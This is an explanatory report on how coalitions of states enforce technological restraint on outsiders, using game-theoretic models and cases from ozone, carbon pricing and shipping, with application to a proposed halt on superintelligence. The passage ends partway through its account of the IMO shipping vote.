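# How coalitions enforce technological restraint on outsiders

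## What a restraint coalition is and what it must achieve

A restraint coalition is a group of states that limits a technology among its own members and tries to make other states limit it too. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty under which governments phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, created one such group. Researchers have proposed another to stop work on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Restraint is difficult in both cases because the technology is useful as well as dangerous, so a state that gives it up loses ground to a state that keeps it.

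The loss can be self-reinforcing. The economist Scott Barrett describes how this happens with pollution in the opening chapter of *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), by the International Task Force on Global Public Goods. When countries cut their emissions, they raise costs for their own industry, dirty production becomes more profitable elsewhere, and other countries emit more. Economists call this leakage, and it puts whoever cuts first at a disadvantage. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, a group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that has drafted an agreement to halt superintelligence, has a similar worry about AI. If only some states sign, the cautious ones slow down while the reckless ones carry on, and governments that foresee this may refuse to sign at all. The abstainers therefore also have to change the choice of the outsider, a state or other actor that has not accepted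 their limits.

### Why outsiders stay out

Safety from a dangerous technology is often a public good, meaning that one country's benefit leaves no less for others and no country can be excluded. When the ozone layer recovers, it also recovers above states that kept making the chemicals that damaged it. An outsider can therefore free-ride, enjoying the safety that others' restraint produces without restraining itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes the reasoning that if the supply of the good is too small, one's own contribution will not make it sufficient, and if the supply is sufficient, one gets the good without contributing.

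*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) gives a rough estimate of how far climate policy falls short when each country counts only the damage to itself. In the paper's simplest model, ten countries of equal size would each set a carbon price at a tenth of the level that is best for the world. With countries' actual sizes, the average price is about 12 per cent of that level. The model assumes that countries differ only in size, but more detailed models that Nordhaus cites give similar results.

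Inside a country, the government deals with free-riding by coercion. It taxes and conscripts people, and jails those who refuse. No institution has that power over states, which join treaties only if they choose to. Barrett concludes that arrangements between states have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party must find it worthwhile to go along, given what it expects the others to do.

### Restraint, denial and dominance

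Members of a restraint coalition give up a technology themselves and ask outsiders to do the same. This gives them a stronger argument than the members of a denial coalition have, who withhold a technology from others while continuing to develop it. The US-led group that restricts exports of advanced chips to China is a current example of a denial coalition. Its members give up sales, so each is tempted to let its own firms fill the orders. In a restraint coalition, each member has a reason to cheat by developing the technology at home, so members must watch one another as well as outsiders. Plans often combine the two approaches. Under the MIRI team's proposal, members would halt their own work towards superintelligence and deny advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to everyone outside.

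A defector is a member that breaks the limits or withdraws to escape them. Defectors can be more dangerous than outsiders because of what they take with them. The MIRI team expects its coalition's members to hold most of the world's AI hardware, so it treats a departing member as an outsized risk.

A coalition also differs from a single dominant power, or hegemon. *The rational enforcement of international law* (Thompson 2009) draws on older work in international relations to explain that a large enough hegemon may enforce a rule alone because its own share of the benefit exceeds the whole cost of enforcement. Most coalition members are not in that position, and they have to agree on what counts as a violation, divide the costs, and refrain from taking over trade their partners have given up.

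Coalitions tend to have trouble keeping their members committed to enforcement. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, Drezner (2000) set out to explain why repeated statistical tests had found either no link or a negative one between the extent of international cooperation and the success of economic sanctions. His explanation is backsliding. States agree to take part, but pressure at home pushes them to resume trade, and the target, expecting this, waits. Coalitions backed by an international organisation did better than a country acting alone, while improvised ones did worse. Sanctions usually have goals other than technological restraint, so the finding does not carry over directly, but the incentive to backslide is the same wherever enforcement means giving up trade.

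### The outsider's choice

A simple inequality helps to keep track of what the coalition has to achieve. It is an illustration and its numbers are invented.

Let b be what the outsider would gain from the technology. By denying supplies, the coalition removes a share d of that gain, which leaves (1−d)b. If the outsider goes ahead anyway, the coalition catches and punishes it with probability p, and the penalty costs it L. If the outsider abstains, it receives s, the benefits that the coalition reserves for those who comply. Going ahead is then worth (1−d)b − pL on average, and abstaining is worth s. The outsider complies when

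s + pL ≥ (1−d)b

Suppose that b = 100, d = 0.3, p = 0.6, L = 80 and s = 25. The left side is 25 + 48 = 73 and the right side is 70, so the outsider complies, but only just. If one large trading partner stays out of the coalition and this halves the penalty to 40, the left side drops to 25 + 24 = 49. The right side is still 70, so the outsider goes ahead.

Better detection would not be enough, because the left side would reach only 65 even if the coalition caught the outsider every time. The coalition would instead have to raise the benefits from 25 to 46, or use denial to cut off 51 per cent of the gain rather than 30. Assuming that the penalty only halves may also be generous. Drezner cites a result from trade theory that a sanctioning group needs more than half of the productive capacity to worsen its target's terms of trade in goods that buyers can easily get elsewhere. Below that point,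 the target mostly finds new partners.

Several things about the terms are easy to miss:

- The gain b is not fixed. Leakage means that the coalition's own restraint can raise it, because an outsider with fewer competitors has more to win.
- What matters is the gain as the outsider's leaders see it. If they come to believe that the technology would endanger their own country, b falls and the coalition has less punishing to do.
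- Benefits count towards s only if the outsider would lose them by going ahead. Aid that arrives either way changes nothing.
- Detection and punishment multiply each other. A huge penalty that the coalition will almost certainly never impose is worth very little.

The terms also differ from one outsider to the next, which is a reason for separate bargains inside a common framework. Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, treats the spread of nuclear weapons as many local rivalries between pairs of states, and argues that the superpowers can design an optimal mix of threats and bribes for them. In this report's notation, choosing that mix means choosing L and s.

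The calculation's main weakness is its assumption that the outsider compares average gains and losses. A government that thinks its survival depends on the technology may set b so high that no penalty or reward available to the coalition will outweigh it.

### The enforcers' choice

Somebody has to impose the penalty, and whoever does takes on losses or risks. A state that bars imports pays more for goods, and a state that attacks a facility risks a war. Every member benefits from the resulting safety, including those that did nothing to help. Each member therefore has an incentive to leave the punishing to others, a problem social scientists call second-order free-riding. A coalition can fail this way even if every member observes the limits at home.

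Thompson, who calls the problem the sanctioners' dilemma, concludes that a single enforcer will act only if the violation harms it more than the material losses and political damage from imposing sanctions combined. The political damage arises because third states may mistake the enforcement for aggression and respond accordingly. Their support reduces this damage, which is one reason enforcers seek legal cover.

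In a coalition, the test applies to each member separately, and each must prefer contributing its share of the punishment to leaving it to others. In the example above, with s = 25 and p = 0.6, the outsider complies as long as the penalty is at least 75, and the coalition starts with 80. A member that contributes 5 of those 80 can resume trade and the outsider will still comply, so that member has no reason to keep contributing. If two such members resume trade, the penalty falls to 70, the left side falls to 67, and the outsider goes ahead. A member that contributes 40 knows that compliance depends on its participation, but it may still leave if the punishment harms it more than the violation would.

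Tougher penalties do not easily solve this. Barrett argues that a punishment must be both severe enough to deter and credible, but severe punishments are generally less credible because they hurt the punishers more. With only two countries, this conflict can disappear. If Canada and the United States each clean up the Great Lakes only on condition that the other does, both know that if one stops, the other will have good reason to stop too. With many countries, such a threat loses credibility. When the United States declined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, other countries were willing to implement it anyway, since abandoning their own emissions cuts would mostly have hurt themselves.

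The most obvious threat, "if you build it, so will we", is close to useless for a restraint coalition, because carrying it out would multiply the danger that the members joined together to avoid. The threat may still deter in a contest between two rivals. A restraint coalition needs what Nordhaus calls an external penalty, one that comes from some other relationship. His example is a whale-protection treaty whose members put a duty on imports from a country that refuses to cooperate, which they can do without killing any whales.

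People, at least, can solve the enforcers' problem. Mathew (2017), in *How the Second-Order Free Rider Problem Is Solved in a Small-Scale Society*, studied the Turkana of Kenya, who use informal punishment to maintain participation in warfare. When presented with hypothetical cases, they also wanted to punish those who failed to punish. Heckathorn (1989), in *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem*, found that cooperation in enforcing a rule was surprisingly robust compared with cooperation in following it, and suggested that hypocrisy may help collective action get started. A denial coalition is the international counterpart of the hypocrite, because its members enforce on others a limit they do not accept for themselves. It is unclear how far any of this applies to states, since a few dozen governments with armies and trade interests are not much like a pastoral community,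 though coalitions do sometimes threaten partners that will not join in the punishment. Thompson adds a reason to enforce that applies more directly to states. An enforcer that expects one unpunished violation to lead to others will consider the long-run value of the rule as well as the immediate damage.

### Why it matters which technology it is

How much a coalition achieves by covering most but not all of the world depends on how states' actions combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three rules. Under summation, the amount of a public good is the total of everyone's contributions. Under the weakest-link rule, it is the smallest contribution, as with a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it is the largest, as when one laboratory's vaccine serves everybody.

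Greenhouse gas emissions follow the summation rule. Every tonne counts equally wherever it comes from, so if states with 60 per cent of emissions cut theirs by half, the world total falls by 30 per cent, less any emissions that shift to other states. Outsiders make the effort less effective and more expensive but don't cancel it. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, observes that Monaco emits too little for its participation to matter much. Polio eradication, by contrast, is a weakest-link problem, because a single country that harbours the virus can undo it everywhere. Barrett puts defence against bioterrorism in the same class, since a pathogen released in one country threatens all the others.

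When a single builder could cause a catastrophe with a technology, safety depends on the least restrained actor. The MIRI team thinks this is true of superintelligence, so one incautious project outside an agreement would nullify the sacrifices of every state inside it. Their view depends on the premise that superintelligence built with present methods would cause human extinction, which many AI researchers dispute. If the danger is milder, AI looks more like pollution, and the harm grows with the number of careless developers.

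Weakest-link problems should be easier to solve, provided the last holdout wants the result. Hirshleifer showed that underprovision is milder under the weakest-link rule, because nobody can rely on others' efforts to make up for their own shortfall. Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* supported the theory. Barrett's account of smallpox describes a case where the last holdout did want the result. Once every other country had eliminated the disease, the last one could do the same and stop paying for vaccination, so countries needed coordination and some money more than they needed threats. He adds that if the last country would still not find elimination worthwhile, the problem becomes a prisoners' dilemma again, where each party does better by defecting whatever the others do. Dangerous technologies will often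 be of that kind, because the last holdout gives up b by abstaining, and b may be largest when everyone else has abstained.

Even so, the strict weakest-link rule probably overstates the case against partial coverage. If ten states each had an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe with the technology, the chance that at least one would do so is about 40 per cent. If nine abstain, it falls to 5 per cent, so the coalition has removed most of the risk. This calculation no longer holds if the nine states' researchers and customers simply move to the tenth, or if the tenth is certain to succeed given time. In the second case the coalition gains only delay, and its value depends on how members use the time.

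### The instruments

Coalitions have five main ways to shift the outsider's choice, and the first four need some means of detecting what the outsider is doing.

- Trade penalties raise L by taxing or barring the outsider's exports.
- Denial of supplies raises d. It works best at a chokepoint, an input that the technology needs and that very few suppliers can make, and it suffers from backfill, when a supplier outside the coalition sells the target what the members withhold.
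- Financial sanctions also raise L, by cutting the outsider's banks and firms off from payments and credit.
- Preventive strikes destroy the capability before it becomes an imminent threat, so they reduce or postpone b as well as imposing a loss.
- Offers of benefits raise s, for instance through aid or through access to safe uses of the technology.

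## How large a coalition must be before joining pays

Whether an outsider gains by joining a coalition depends partly on how many states are already in it. A larger coalition can impose heavier penalties on outsiders, but it also produces more safety that they can enjoy without joining. Economists have worked out the balance between these effects mainly for climate treaties, where costs are easier to estimate than for weapons or AI.

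### Agreements that enforce themselves

In a 1994 paper on environmental agreements, Barrett used a test that economists had first developed for cartels. A coalition is internally stable if no member would be better off leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would be better off joining. Hagen and Schneider (2017), in *Boon or Bane?*, write the two conditions for a coalition of k identical countries roughly as follows:

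- Internal: a member's payoff in a coalition of k is at least an outsider's payoff when the coalition has k − 1 members.
- External: an outsider's payoff when the coalition has k members is greater than a member's payoff in a coalition of k + 1.

A country applying this test assumes that no other country will join or leave the coalition in response to its move, though the remaining members may restrain themselves less.

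An example with invented numbers shows how hard the test is to pass. Ten equal countries each decide whether to restrain themselves. A country that does so provides every country, itself included, with a benefit of 1, but gives up 2.5. Acting alone, it would have a net loss of 1.5, so no country restrains itself. If all ten did, each would gain 10 − 2.5 = 7.5.

Now suppose some of them form a coalition, whose members restrain themselves whenever this benefits the group. One member's restraint is worth 1 to each member, so it benefits the group once there are three members. Each of the three then gets 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. If one left, the other two would stop restraining themselves and it would get nothing, so it stays. The seven outsiders each get 3 without restraining themselves. An outsider that joined would get 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, so they stay out.

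Coalitions of more than three countries are unstable because each member gains by leaving. A member of a coalition of four gets 1.5 but could get 3 by leaving, because the other three would still restrain themselves. This holds at every size up to ten, where a member gets 7.5 but could get 9 by leaving. Three is therefore the only stable size at which any country restrains itself, and at that size the ten countries together gain 22.5 out of a possible 75.

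A higher cost of restraint can support a larger coalition, but its members then gain less. If restraint cost 9.5, all ten countries would stay in, since the other nine would abandon restraint if one left, but each would gain only 0.5. Without penalties on outsiders, coalitions tend to be either small or shallow, a pattern Nordhaus calls the small coalition paradox. Hagen and Schneider also get a stable size of three when countries choose how much to restrain themselves and costs rise with the square of the effort, so the pattern does not depend on restraint being all or nothing.

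### A penalty that grows with membership

Now suppose each member of an active coalition imposes a penalty of 0.3 on every outsider, at no loss to itself. An outsider that joins an already active coalition gives up 2.5 and gains 1 from its own restraint, so it loses 1.5 on balance. This loss is the same whatever the coalition's size, but the total penalty for staying out rises with each new member.

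| Members already in | Staying out, no penalty | Staying out, with penalty | Joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 6.3 | 7.5 |

An outsider gains by joining a coalition that already has six members, and is indifferent about joining one that has five. Each new member raises the penalty on those still outside, so a coalition of six grows until all ten have joined. A coalition of five shrinks, because a member gets 2.5 by staying and would get 2.8 by leaving. Members keep leaving until three are left.

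The same countries with the same penalty can end up with three members or ten, depending on how many the coalition starts with. The tipping point is the net cost of joining divided by the penalty per member, here 1.5 ÷ 0.3 = 5. A higher penalty lowers the tipping point, and with a penalty above 0.5 per member, the three countries that would cooperate anyway are enough to make the coalition grow.

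### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus modeled a scheme of this kind with realistic numbers. His model divides the world into 15 regions: nine large economies, such as the United States, the EU, China and India, and six groupings, such as Latin America. Club members keep their domestic carbon price at or above an agreed target and charge a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus assumes that non-members do not retaliate.

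The tariff covers all goods, not just those whose production emits a lot of carbon, because it is meant to get countries to join. A duty based on carbon content would miss most emissions. The United States exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity, for example, so such a duty would hardly affect its coal-fired power stations.

A tariff can reverse the United States' incentive to stay out. Suppose all other high-income countries have joined and the target price is $25 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Without a tariff, the United States gains $7.0 billion a year by staying out and loses $1.2 billion by joining. With a 4 per cent tariff, it loses $8.6 billion by staying out and gains $35.5 billion by joining.

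Most of that swing comes from the gains of imposing the tariff rather than from avoiding it. The United States would lose $15.6 billion from the tariff as an outsider, but would gain $36.7 billion as a member by taxing the remaining outsiders' goods, since a modest tariff forces foreign sellers to accept lower prices. This makes it easier to get members to punish outsiders, because they profit from doing so. But much of the reward then depends on some countries staying outside and not retaliating.

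Nordhaus ran the model for four target prices and for tariffs from 0 to 10 per cent. He used a stricter test than Barrett's, requiring that no group of countries could gain by acting together to join or leave the coalition.

| Target price per tonne | Emissions cut if all join | What tariffs achieve |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | All regions join at low tariffs |
| $25 | 18% | All regions join at low tariffs |
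| $50 | 36% | A tariff of 5% or more secures over 90% of the possible gains |
| $100 | 72% | Some regions stay out even at 10% |

No region joined at any carbon price when the tariff was zero. Nordhaus also started the model from the original Kyoto Protocol members, again without penalties, and every run ended with countries acting alone. With tariffs, regions that emit a lot of carbon relative to their economic output were the most likely to stay out. South Africa joined in 45 per cent of the cases and India in 53 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for the EU.

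The $100 target fails because the tariff does not rise with the target carbon price. For a country that would price carbon at a tenth of the global figure if left to itself, a $25 target means going from $2.50 to $25, and a $100 target means going from $10 to $100. The cost of cutting emissions rises steeply over that range, while a 10 per cent tariff costs the country the same in both cases. Many regions therefore prefer to pay the tariff. A club with few members taxes little of the outsiders' trade, which makes staying out cheaper still. At medium tariffs, the world average carbon price is lower with a $100 target than with a $50 one.

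The 2015 model covers a single period, so it can't show whether a club would survive as its target price rises over time. Nordhaus published a dynamic version in 2021. *The Optimal Design of Climate Agreements* (Bourany 2025) cites it for the point that technological change in carbon-free energy gives countries opportunities to adopt climate policies. In the ten-country example, such change would lower the cost of restraint. If the cost fell from 2.5 to 1.9, the tipping point would drop from five members to three.

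### When outsiders retaliate

Nordhaus would amend trade law to allow the tariffs and prohibit retaliation. But a government that has rejected the club's limits seems unlikely to accept a ban on retaliating. Hagen and Schneider note that China has already threatened a trade war over carbon duties at the border. They therefore compared clubs without tariffs, clubs with tariffs, and clubs whose outsiders retaliate with equal tariffs.

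Their main result holds because, once both sides impose tariffs, a country wants to be on the larger side, where it has fewer opponents. In a coalition of k out of N countries, a member faces tariffs from N − k outsiders. If it left, it would face tariffs from the k − 1 remaining members. Tariffs therefore hold the coalition together only when k is larger than (N + 1)/2, and weaken it when k is smaller.

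Retaliation also raises the tipping point in the ten-country example. If each outsider lowers every member's payoff by 0.3, a country is indifferent about joining when there are already seven members, rather than five. The coalition of three collapses, because its members used to get 0.5 each and seven retaliating outsiders now take 2.1 from each of them. A small group that can cooperate without penalties may therefore collapse if it imposes them.

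Hagen and Schneider then simulated the world economy with 15 regions, Nordhaus's four carbon prices and tariffs of up to 10 per cent. High enough tariffs could still hold a coalition of every region together once it existed. But in every case with retaliation, having no cooperation at all was also stable, and a coalition needed well over half of world GDP before it would grow. If a coalition that was stable without tariffs began to impose them, in most cases it would collapse. It would grow only at the lowest carbon price, or at $25 with tariffs above 7 per cent.

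The simulations assume outsiders copy the club's tariff rate exactly, which a real government might not do. They also assume the club can punish any outsider. Hagen and Schneider cite work by Böhringer and Rutherford suggesting that even a trade war would not be a credible threat against the United States, because its market power is too great. If that is right, it matters which states start the coalition as well as how many.

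### Leaving some states out, or asking them for less

Nordhaus fixed the carbon price and the tariff in advance and observed who joined. Bourany instead looked for the combination of members, carbon tax and tariff that maximises world welfare, given that countries may leave. The best club includes every country except several fossil fuel producers, chiefly Russia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran. It has a carbon tax of about $110 a tonne and a tariff of about 50 per cent on outsiders' goods. Without free-riding, the best tax would be about $130 a tonne, with every country taking part.

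Higher tariffs on all goods do not bring in the oil and gas producers, because a country can lose no more than it gains from trade. Bourany simulates all other countries putting a 500 per cent tariff on one country at a time, a level beyond which further increases make almost no difference. China, Japan and Europe would lose more than 5 per cent of consumption. Russia and the Middle East would lose less because they trade less, and a carbon tax would cost them more than it costs most countries. Bourany finds it better to leave them out than to cut the tax far enough to suit them, and the club still achieves about 90 per cent of the gain available with everyone in. A heavy tariff specifically on oil and gas exports could bring in even these states, evidently because they cannot easily replace that income.

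These results also assume that outsiders do not retaliate, but Bourany modelled cases where they do. When outsiders respond with tariffs a tenth as high as the club's, the achievable carbon tax falls below $100. When they match the club's tariffs, a large club does better than it would without retaliation. It can threaten a trade war with tariffs of 100 per cent, and every country joins at the ideal carbon tax. This is consistent with Hagen and Schneider's threshold, since escalation favours the larger side, but it does not show how a club becomes the larger side.

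A small group could avoid that problem by demanding less. *Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson 2024) proposes a first tier of leading countries that set a high carbon price and use tariffs to make all other countries adopt a fixed fraction of it. The leaders choose the highest fraction that the others will accept without starting a trade war. Because the others' carbon price rises with the leaders' price, each extra emissions cut by the leaders also produces cuts elsewhere, which gives the leaders a reason to cut more than they otherwise would.

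In Iverson's main case, the United States and the EU form the first tier, and the second tier adopts a carbon price 43 per cent as high as theirs. The world then makes about a third of the emissions cuts that would be best for it. A conventional club of the same two members achieves 9 per cent of those cuts, compared with 7 per cent when every country acts alone. If the United States and the EU were unwilling to threaten each other with tariffs, the tiered club would achieve 16 per cent.

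I would not put much weight on the exact fraction, but the comparison is informative.

Iverson assumes that the acceptable fraction rises in proportion to the leaders' share of world GDP, and calls this formula ad hoc. The model therefore assumes that outsiders will not retaliate as long as the leaders stay within that fraction.

### Countries that look further ahead

Barrett's test assumes that a country expects the rest of the coalition to stay together after it leaves. Vosooghi, Arvaniti and van der Ploeg (2022), in *Self-Enforcing Climate Coalitions for Farsighted Countries*, consider this unrealistic and argue that it makes leaving look more attractive than it is. In their model, countries work out which further departures would follow their own, and count only those that would last.

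In the simplified ten-country example without a penalty, countries that look only one step ahead can sustain a coalition of three, as before. Countries that foresee the whole sequence of departures can sustain three, six or nine. A member of a coalition of six gets 3.5 and stays, because it would end up with 3 if it left. Coalitions of five and four are unstable, so others would keep leaving until three remained. Coalitions of seven and eight shrink to six, but a coalition of nine holds because a member gets 6.5 and would end up with 6 by leaving.

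Vosooghi and colleagues allow for several coalitions at once and for groups that leave together, in a model that combines the climate with economic growth. They too find that much larger coalitions can last, and that coalitions of different sizes can exist side by side. These results depend on governments expecting one departure to set off others. A government that expects the others to stay does best by leaving, as in Barrett's model. Iverson, who keeps the one-step test as the more cautious choice, notes that the hopeful results rest on strong assumptions that are unlikely to hold in practice.

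### What carries over to dangerous technologies

The tipping point should carry over to restraint coalitions, since it requires only that the penalty grow with the number of states imposing it. Founders would then have reason to gather members quietly before they threaten anyone, especially if outsiders can retaliate. They could also delay the penalties until enough states have signed.

Small tariffs may be too weak to enforce restraint on technologies that countries value more highly. In the ten-country example, an outsider lost 1.5 on balance by joining. If the loss from restraint were 4.5 instead of 2.5, joining would leave it 3.5 worse off, while penalties from all nine other countries would take only 2.7 from it. No coalition would be large enough to make joining worthwhile at that penalty, so there would be no tipping point. Nordhaus's $100 target fails for much the same reason. Larger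 tariffs help only up to the limit Bourany describes, a loss of somewhat more than 5 per cent of consumption for the countries that depend most on trade. A government that expects a weapon or an AI system to decide its survival could easily put the gain, b in the earlier compliance inequality, far above that.

Hold-outs also matter more when safety depends on the least restrained state, because one may be enough to defeat the coalition's purpose. Bourany's club can do without Russia because climate damage depends on total emissions. Iverson's solution of asking outsiders for 43 per cent of the leaders' restraint makes sense only if partial restraint reduces the danger. A limit on the size of AI training runs might be adjusted in this way, but a ban on building something that would cause a catastrophe the first time it was built could not. Nordhaus left catastrophic thresholds out of his model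 and expected them to raise different problems for designing an agreement.

The same feature may weaken one incentive to leave. In the coalition of three, each member stays because its departure would end everyone's restraint. If a single defector can cause the catastrophe, or prompt the others to restart their own programmes, it cannot count on the others' restraint to keep it safe. This gives a government that fears the technology a good reason to stay, but it has much less effect on one that believes it can build the technology safely, or that being first matters more than being safe.

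## Trade penalties in practice for ozone, carbon and shipping

Every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, which bars trade with non-parties in the chemicals it controls. The EU's newer charge on carbon-intensive imports has pushed some governments towards pricing carbon themselves. In shipping, by contrast, the United States opposed a global charge on emissions and threatened the states that supported it, and those states have still not managed to adopt it.

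### The Montreal Protocol's trade ban

Governments signed the protocol in 1987 to cut production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers put in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foams, and of halons, which they put in fire extinguishers. Article 4 tells parties how to treat states outside the treaty:

- From 1990, parties stopped importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties.
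- From 1993, under an amendment that widened the original rule, all parties stopped exporting the chemicals to non-parties.
- Parties also agreed to stop importing listed products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners.
- They considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics that factories had cleaned with CFCs, and decided that this was not feasible.

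In the compliance inequality, the import bans raised the penalty L and the export ban raised the denied share d. Non-parties with CFC factories lost customers, and those without them lost suppliers. Non-parties could still trade with each other, but their number shrank as more states joined. A state that had not signed could avoid the bans by showing that it observed the limits, so the penalty depended on conduct rather than membership.

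The protocol could take effect only after at least 11 states, accounting for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it. No party therefore had to restrain itself or punish anyone until the coalition was large. The tipping-point models support this sequence. The treaty came into force in January 1989, and by 2009 every member state of the United Nations had ratified it.

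How much the trade ban contributed to this is disputed. Barrett gives it much of the credit in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). Without a ban, CFC production could have moved to non-parties, making restraint pointless as well as expensive. The ban stopped that leakage, so parties had their own reason to enforce it, which made the threat credible. They seldom had to carry it out, because the countries with the most to lose joined.

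The rival explanation is that countries joined the Montreal Protocol because restraint was cheap. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that complying would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $1 trillion in benefits, even if no other country acted. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. China and India stayed out until the parties agreed in 1990 to create a fund for developing countries' extra costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

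The low cost explains why the United States acted, but not why governments that expected to gain much less from a repaired ozone layer also acted. China and India had known about the trade ban since 1987 but joined only after the parties created the fund, which is evidence that the ban alone was not enough. It is weaker evidence that money alone would have been enough. The fund was created in the year the import ban began, and the export ban was due in 1993, so a government that joined between those dates gained the money and avoided the penalty at the same time.

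### The EU's carbon border charge

The EU requires its heavy industry to surrender an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emits, though it gives some allowances away. Its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) extends that cost to imported iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. From October 2023 importers only had to report emissions. The definitive phase, in which they owe money, began on 1 January 2026.

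An importer works out the charge in four steps:

1. It counts the emissions released in making the goods, using data from the plant or default values that the EU sets for each product and country of origin.
2. It subtracts an amount reflecting the free allowances that EU producers still receive. According to the International Carbon Action Partnership, ICAP, these shrink by 2.5 per cent a year in 2026 and 2027, and the EU will end them for these sectors by 2034.
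3. It multiplies the remaining tonnes by the price of a certificate, which follows the average price at EU allowance auctions. The European Commission's *Price of CBAM certificates* gives €75.36 for the first quarter of 2026.
4. It deducts any carbon price that the producer has actually paid abroad.

Suppose, with invented quantities, that making a tonne of steel emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and that an EU plant would have received free allowances for 1.4 tonnes before the phase-out. The first cut of 2.5 per cent reduces the free allowances to 1.365 tonnes, so the importer pays for the other 0.635 tonnes, about €48. Once free allowances end, the importer pays for all 2 tonnes, about €151 at the same carbon price. If the producer has already paid €20 per tonne of emissions at home, €40 is deducted and the importer pays €111.

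Unlike Nordhaus's uniform tariff, this charge applies only to particular goods and depends on the emissions from making them. A clean steel mill in a country with no climate policy pays little, and the country's other exports face no charge. S&P Global's *EU institutions split on scope of CBAM expansion* (2026) puts imports in the initial scope at $103 billion, out of well over $2 trillion of goods the EU imports each year. Modelling in the European Commission's *The application of the Regulation on the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2025) puts the effect on the combined GDP of the least developed countries at less than 0.01 per cent by 2035. A penalty that small could not force a reluctant government into a climate club, but the EU can defend it as equal treatment of domestic and foreign producers, which would be hard to do for a tariff on unrelated goods.

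Most of the pressure on governments comes from the fourth step. A government that prices carbon can keep some of the money its exporters' customers would otherwise pay the EU. The EU has ruled out the obvious ways to get this benefit without a real carbon price. According to SteelOrbis' *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*, a foreign carbon price counts only if it is binding and applies to goods sold at home as well as to exports, and importers must subtract rebates and free allowances before claiming the deduction. The EU's list of recognised systems includes those of China, India, South Korea, Türkiye and the United Kingdom.

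Türkiye is the clearest example of a government responding to the charge. It passed a climate law in July 2025 and issued binding rules for an emissions market on 27 August 2026. Hergüner Bilgen Üçer's *Navigating The 2026 Carbon Frontier* (2026) describes trading obligations for installations that emit more than 50,000 tonnes a year. Moreschi and Medinilla, in *CBAM turns inward*, also see an effect on carbon pricing in Brazil and China. The Commission says the charge has contributed to a worldwide trend towards carbon pricing, citing 80 schemes that cover about 28 per cent of global emissions. But the Commission is assessing its own policy, and its count includes schemes much older than the charge, such as the EU's own.

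A new scheme may also cost exporters very little. The UK will recognise India's carbon market when the UK border charge starts in January 2027, but according to Business Standard's *CBAM*, the discount will probably be small at first because the Indian market is still at an early stage.

There is less evidence on firms, partly because importers cannot buy certificates until February 2027 and their first annual declarations are not due until that September. The Commission cites an early study of Indian steel exporters by Vriz, Cojoianu and colleagues. It found that firms with emissions close to or below the EU average kept their export volumes steady and raised prices by 2 to 3 per cent, while high-emission firms' prices fell by about 9 per cent. Trade volumes alone are a poor guide to the charge's effect. EU imports of one common type of Indian steel were almost six times as high in January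 to July 2026 as a year earlier, despite the charge. SMM's *CBAM Costs and Emissions Data Reshape European Procurement of Indian Steel* attributes the jump to an unusually weak 2025 and to buyers timing deliveries around import quotas.

Exporters can also adapt without cutting any emissions. A company with one clean plant and one dirty plant can send the clean plant's output to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, a practice known as resource shuffling. The Indian price gap shows that clean steel has become more valuable in Europe, which rewards shuffling as much as investment. The EU is considering tighter rules, including limits on the use of plant data from countries it judges risky. Buyers can also avoid the charge by importing finished goods instead of the metal inside them, so EU institutions are negotiating an extension to products worth up to $255 billion a year.

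Foreign governments have objected mainly through diplomacy and litigation. India and South Africa have repeatedly condemned the charge as unilateral, and the dispute resurfaced at the COP30 climate summit in November 2025, according to the Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU’s Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026). Russia opened a case at the World Trade Organization. The United States obtained a promise of more flexibility in an August 2025 joint trade statement with the EU. Moreschi and Medinilla report that the reforms now under negotiation would explicitly limit exemptions granted through trade agreements. Stronger retaliation may still come, because the first bills are not yet due.

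### The shipping vote

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, came close to creating an emissions charge for ships. Under its net-zero framework, ships would have to meet two tiers of limits on the emissions intensity of their fuel. Ships that missed a limit would buy "remedial units", at a price that depended on the tier, and the money would help developing countries to clean up their shipping. The framework would amend MARPOL, the main convention on pollution from ships, which requires its parties to treat visiting ships from non-parties no more favourably than other ships, so a country could not protect its fleet merely by staying out.

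In April 2025, 63 states backed the framework. The United States set out to stop it before the formal adoption vote that October. In August, Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries*, called it a global carbon tax and promised to defeat it. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025) reports threats of tariffs and port taxes, and the Journal of Commerce also reports threats of sanctions and visa refusals for states that voted in favour.

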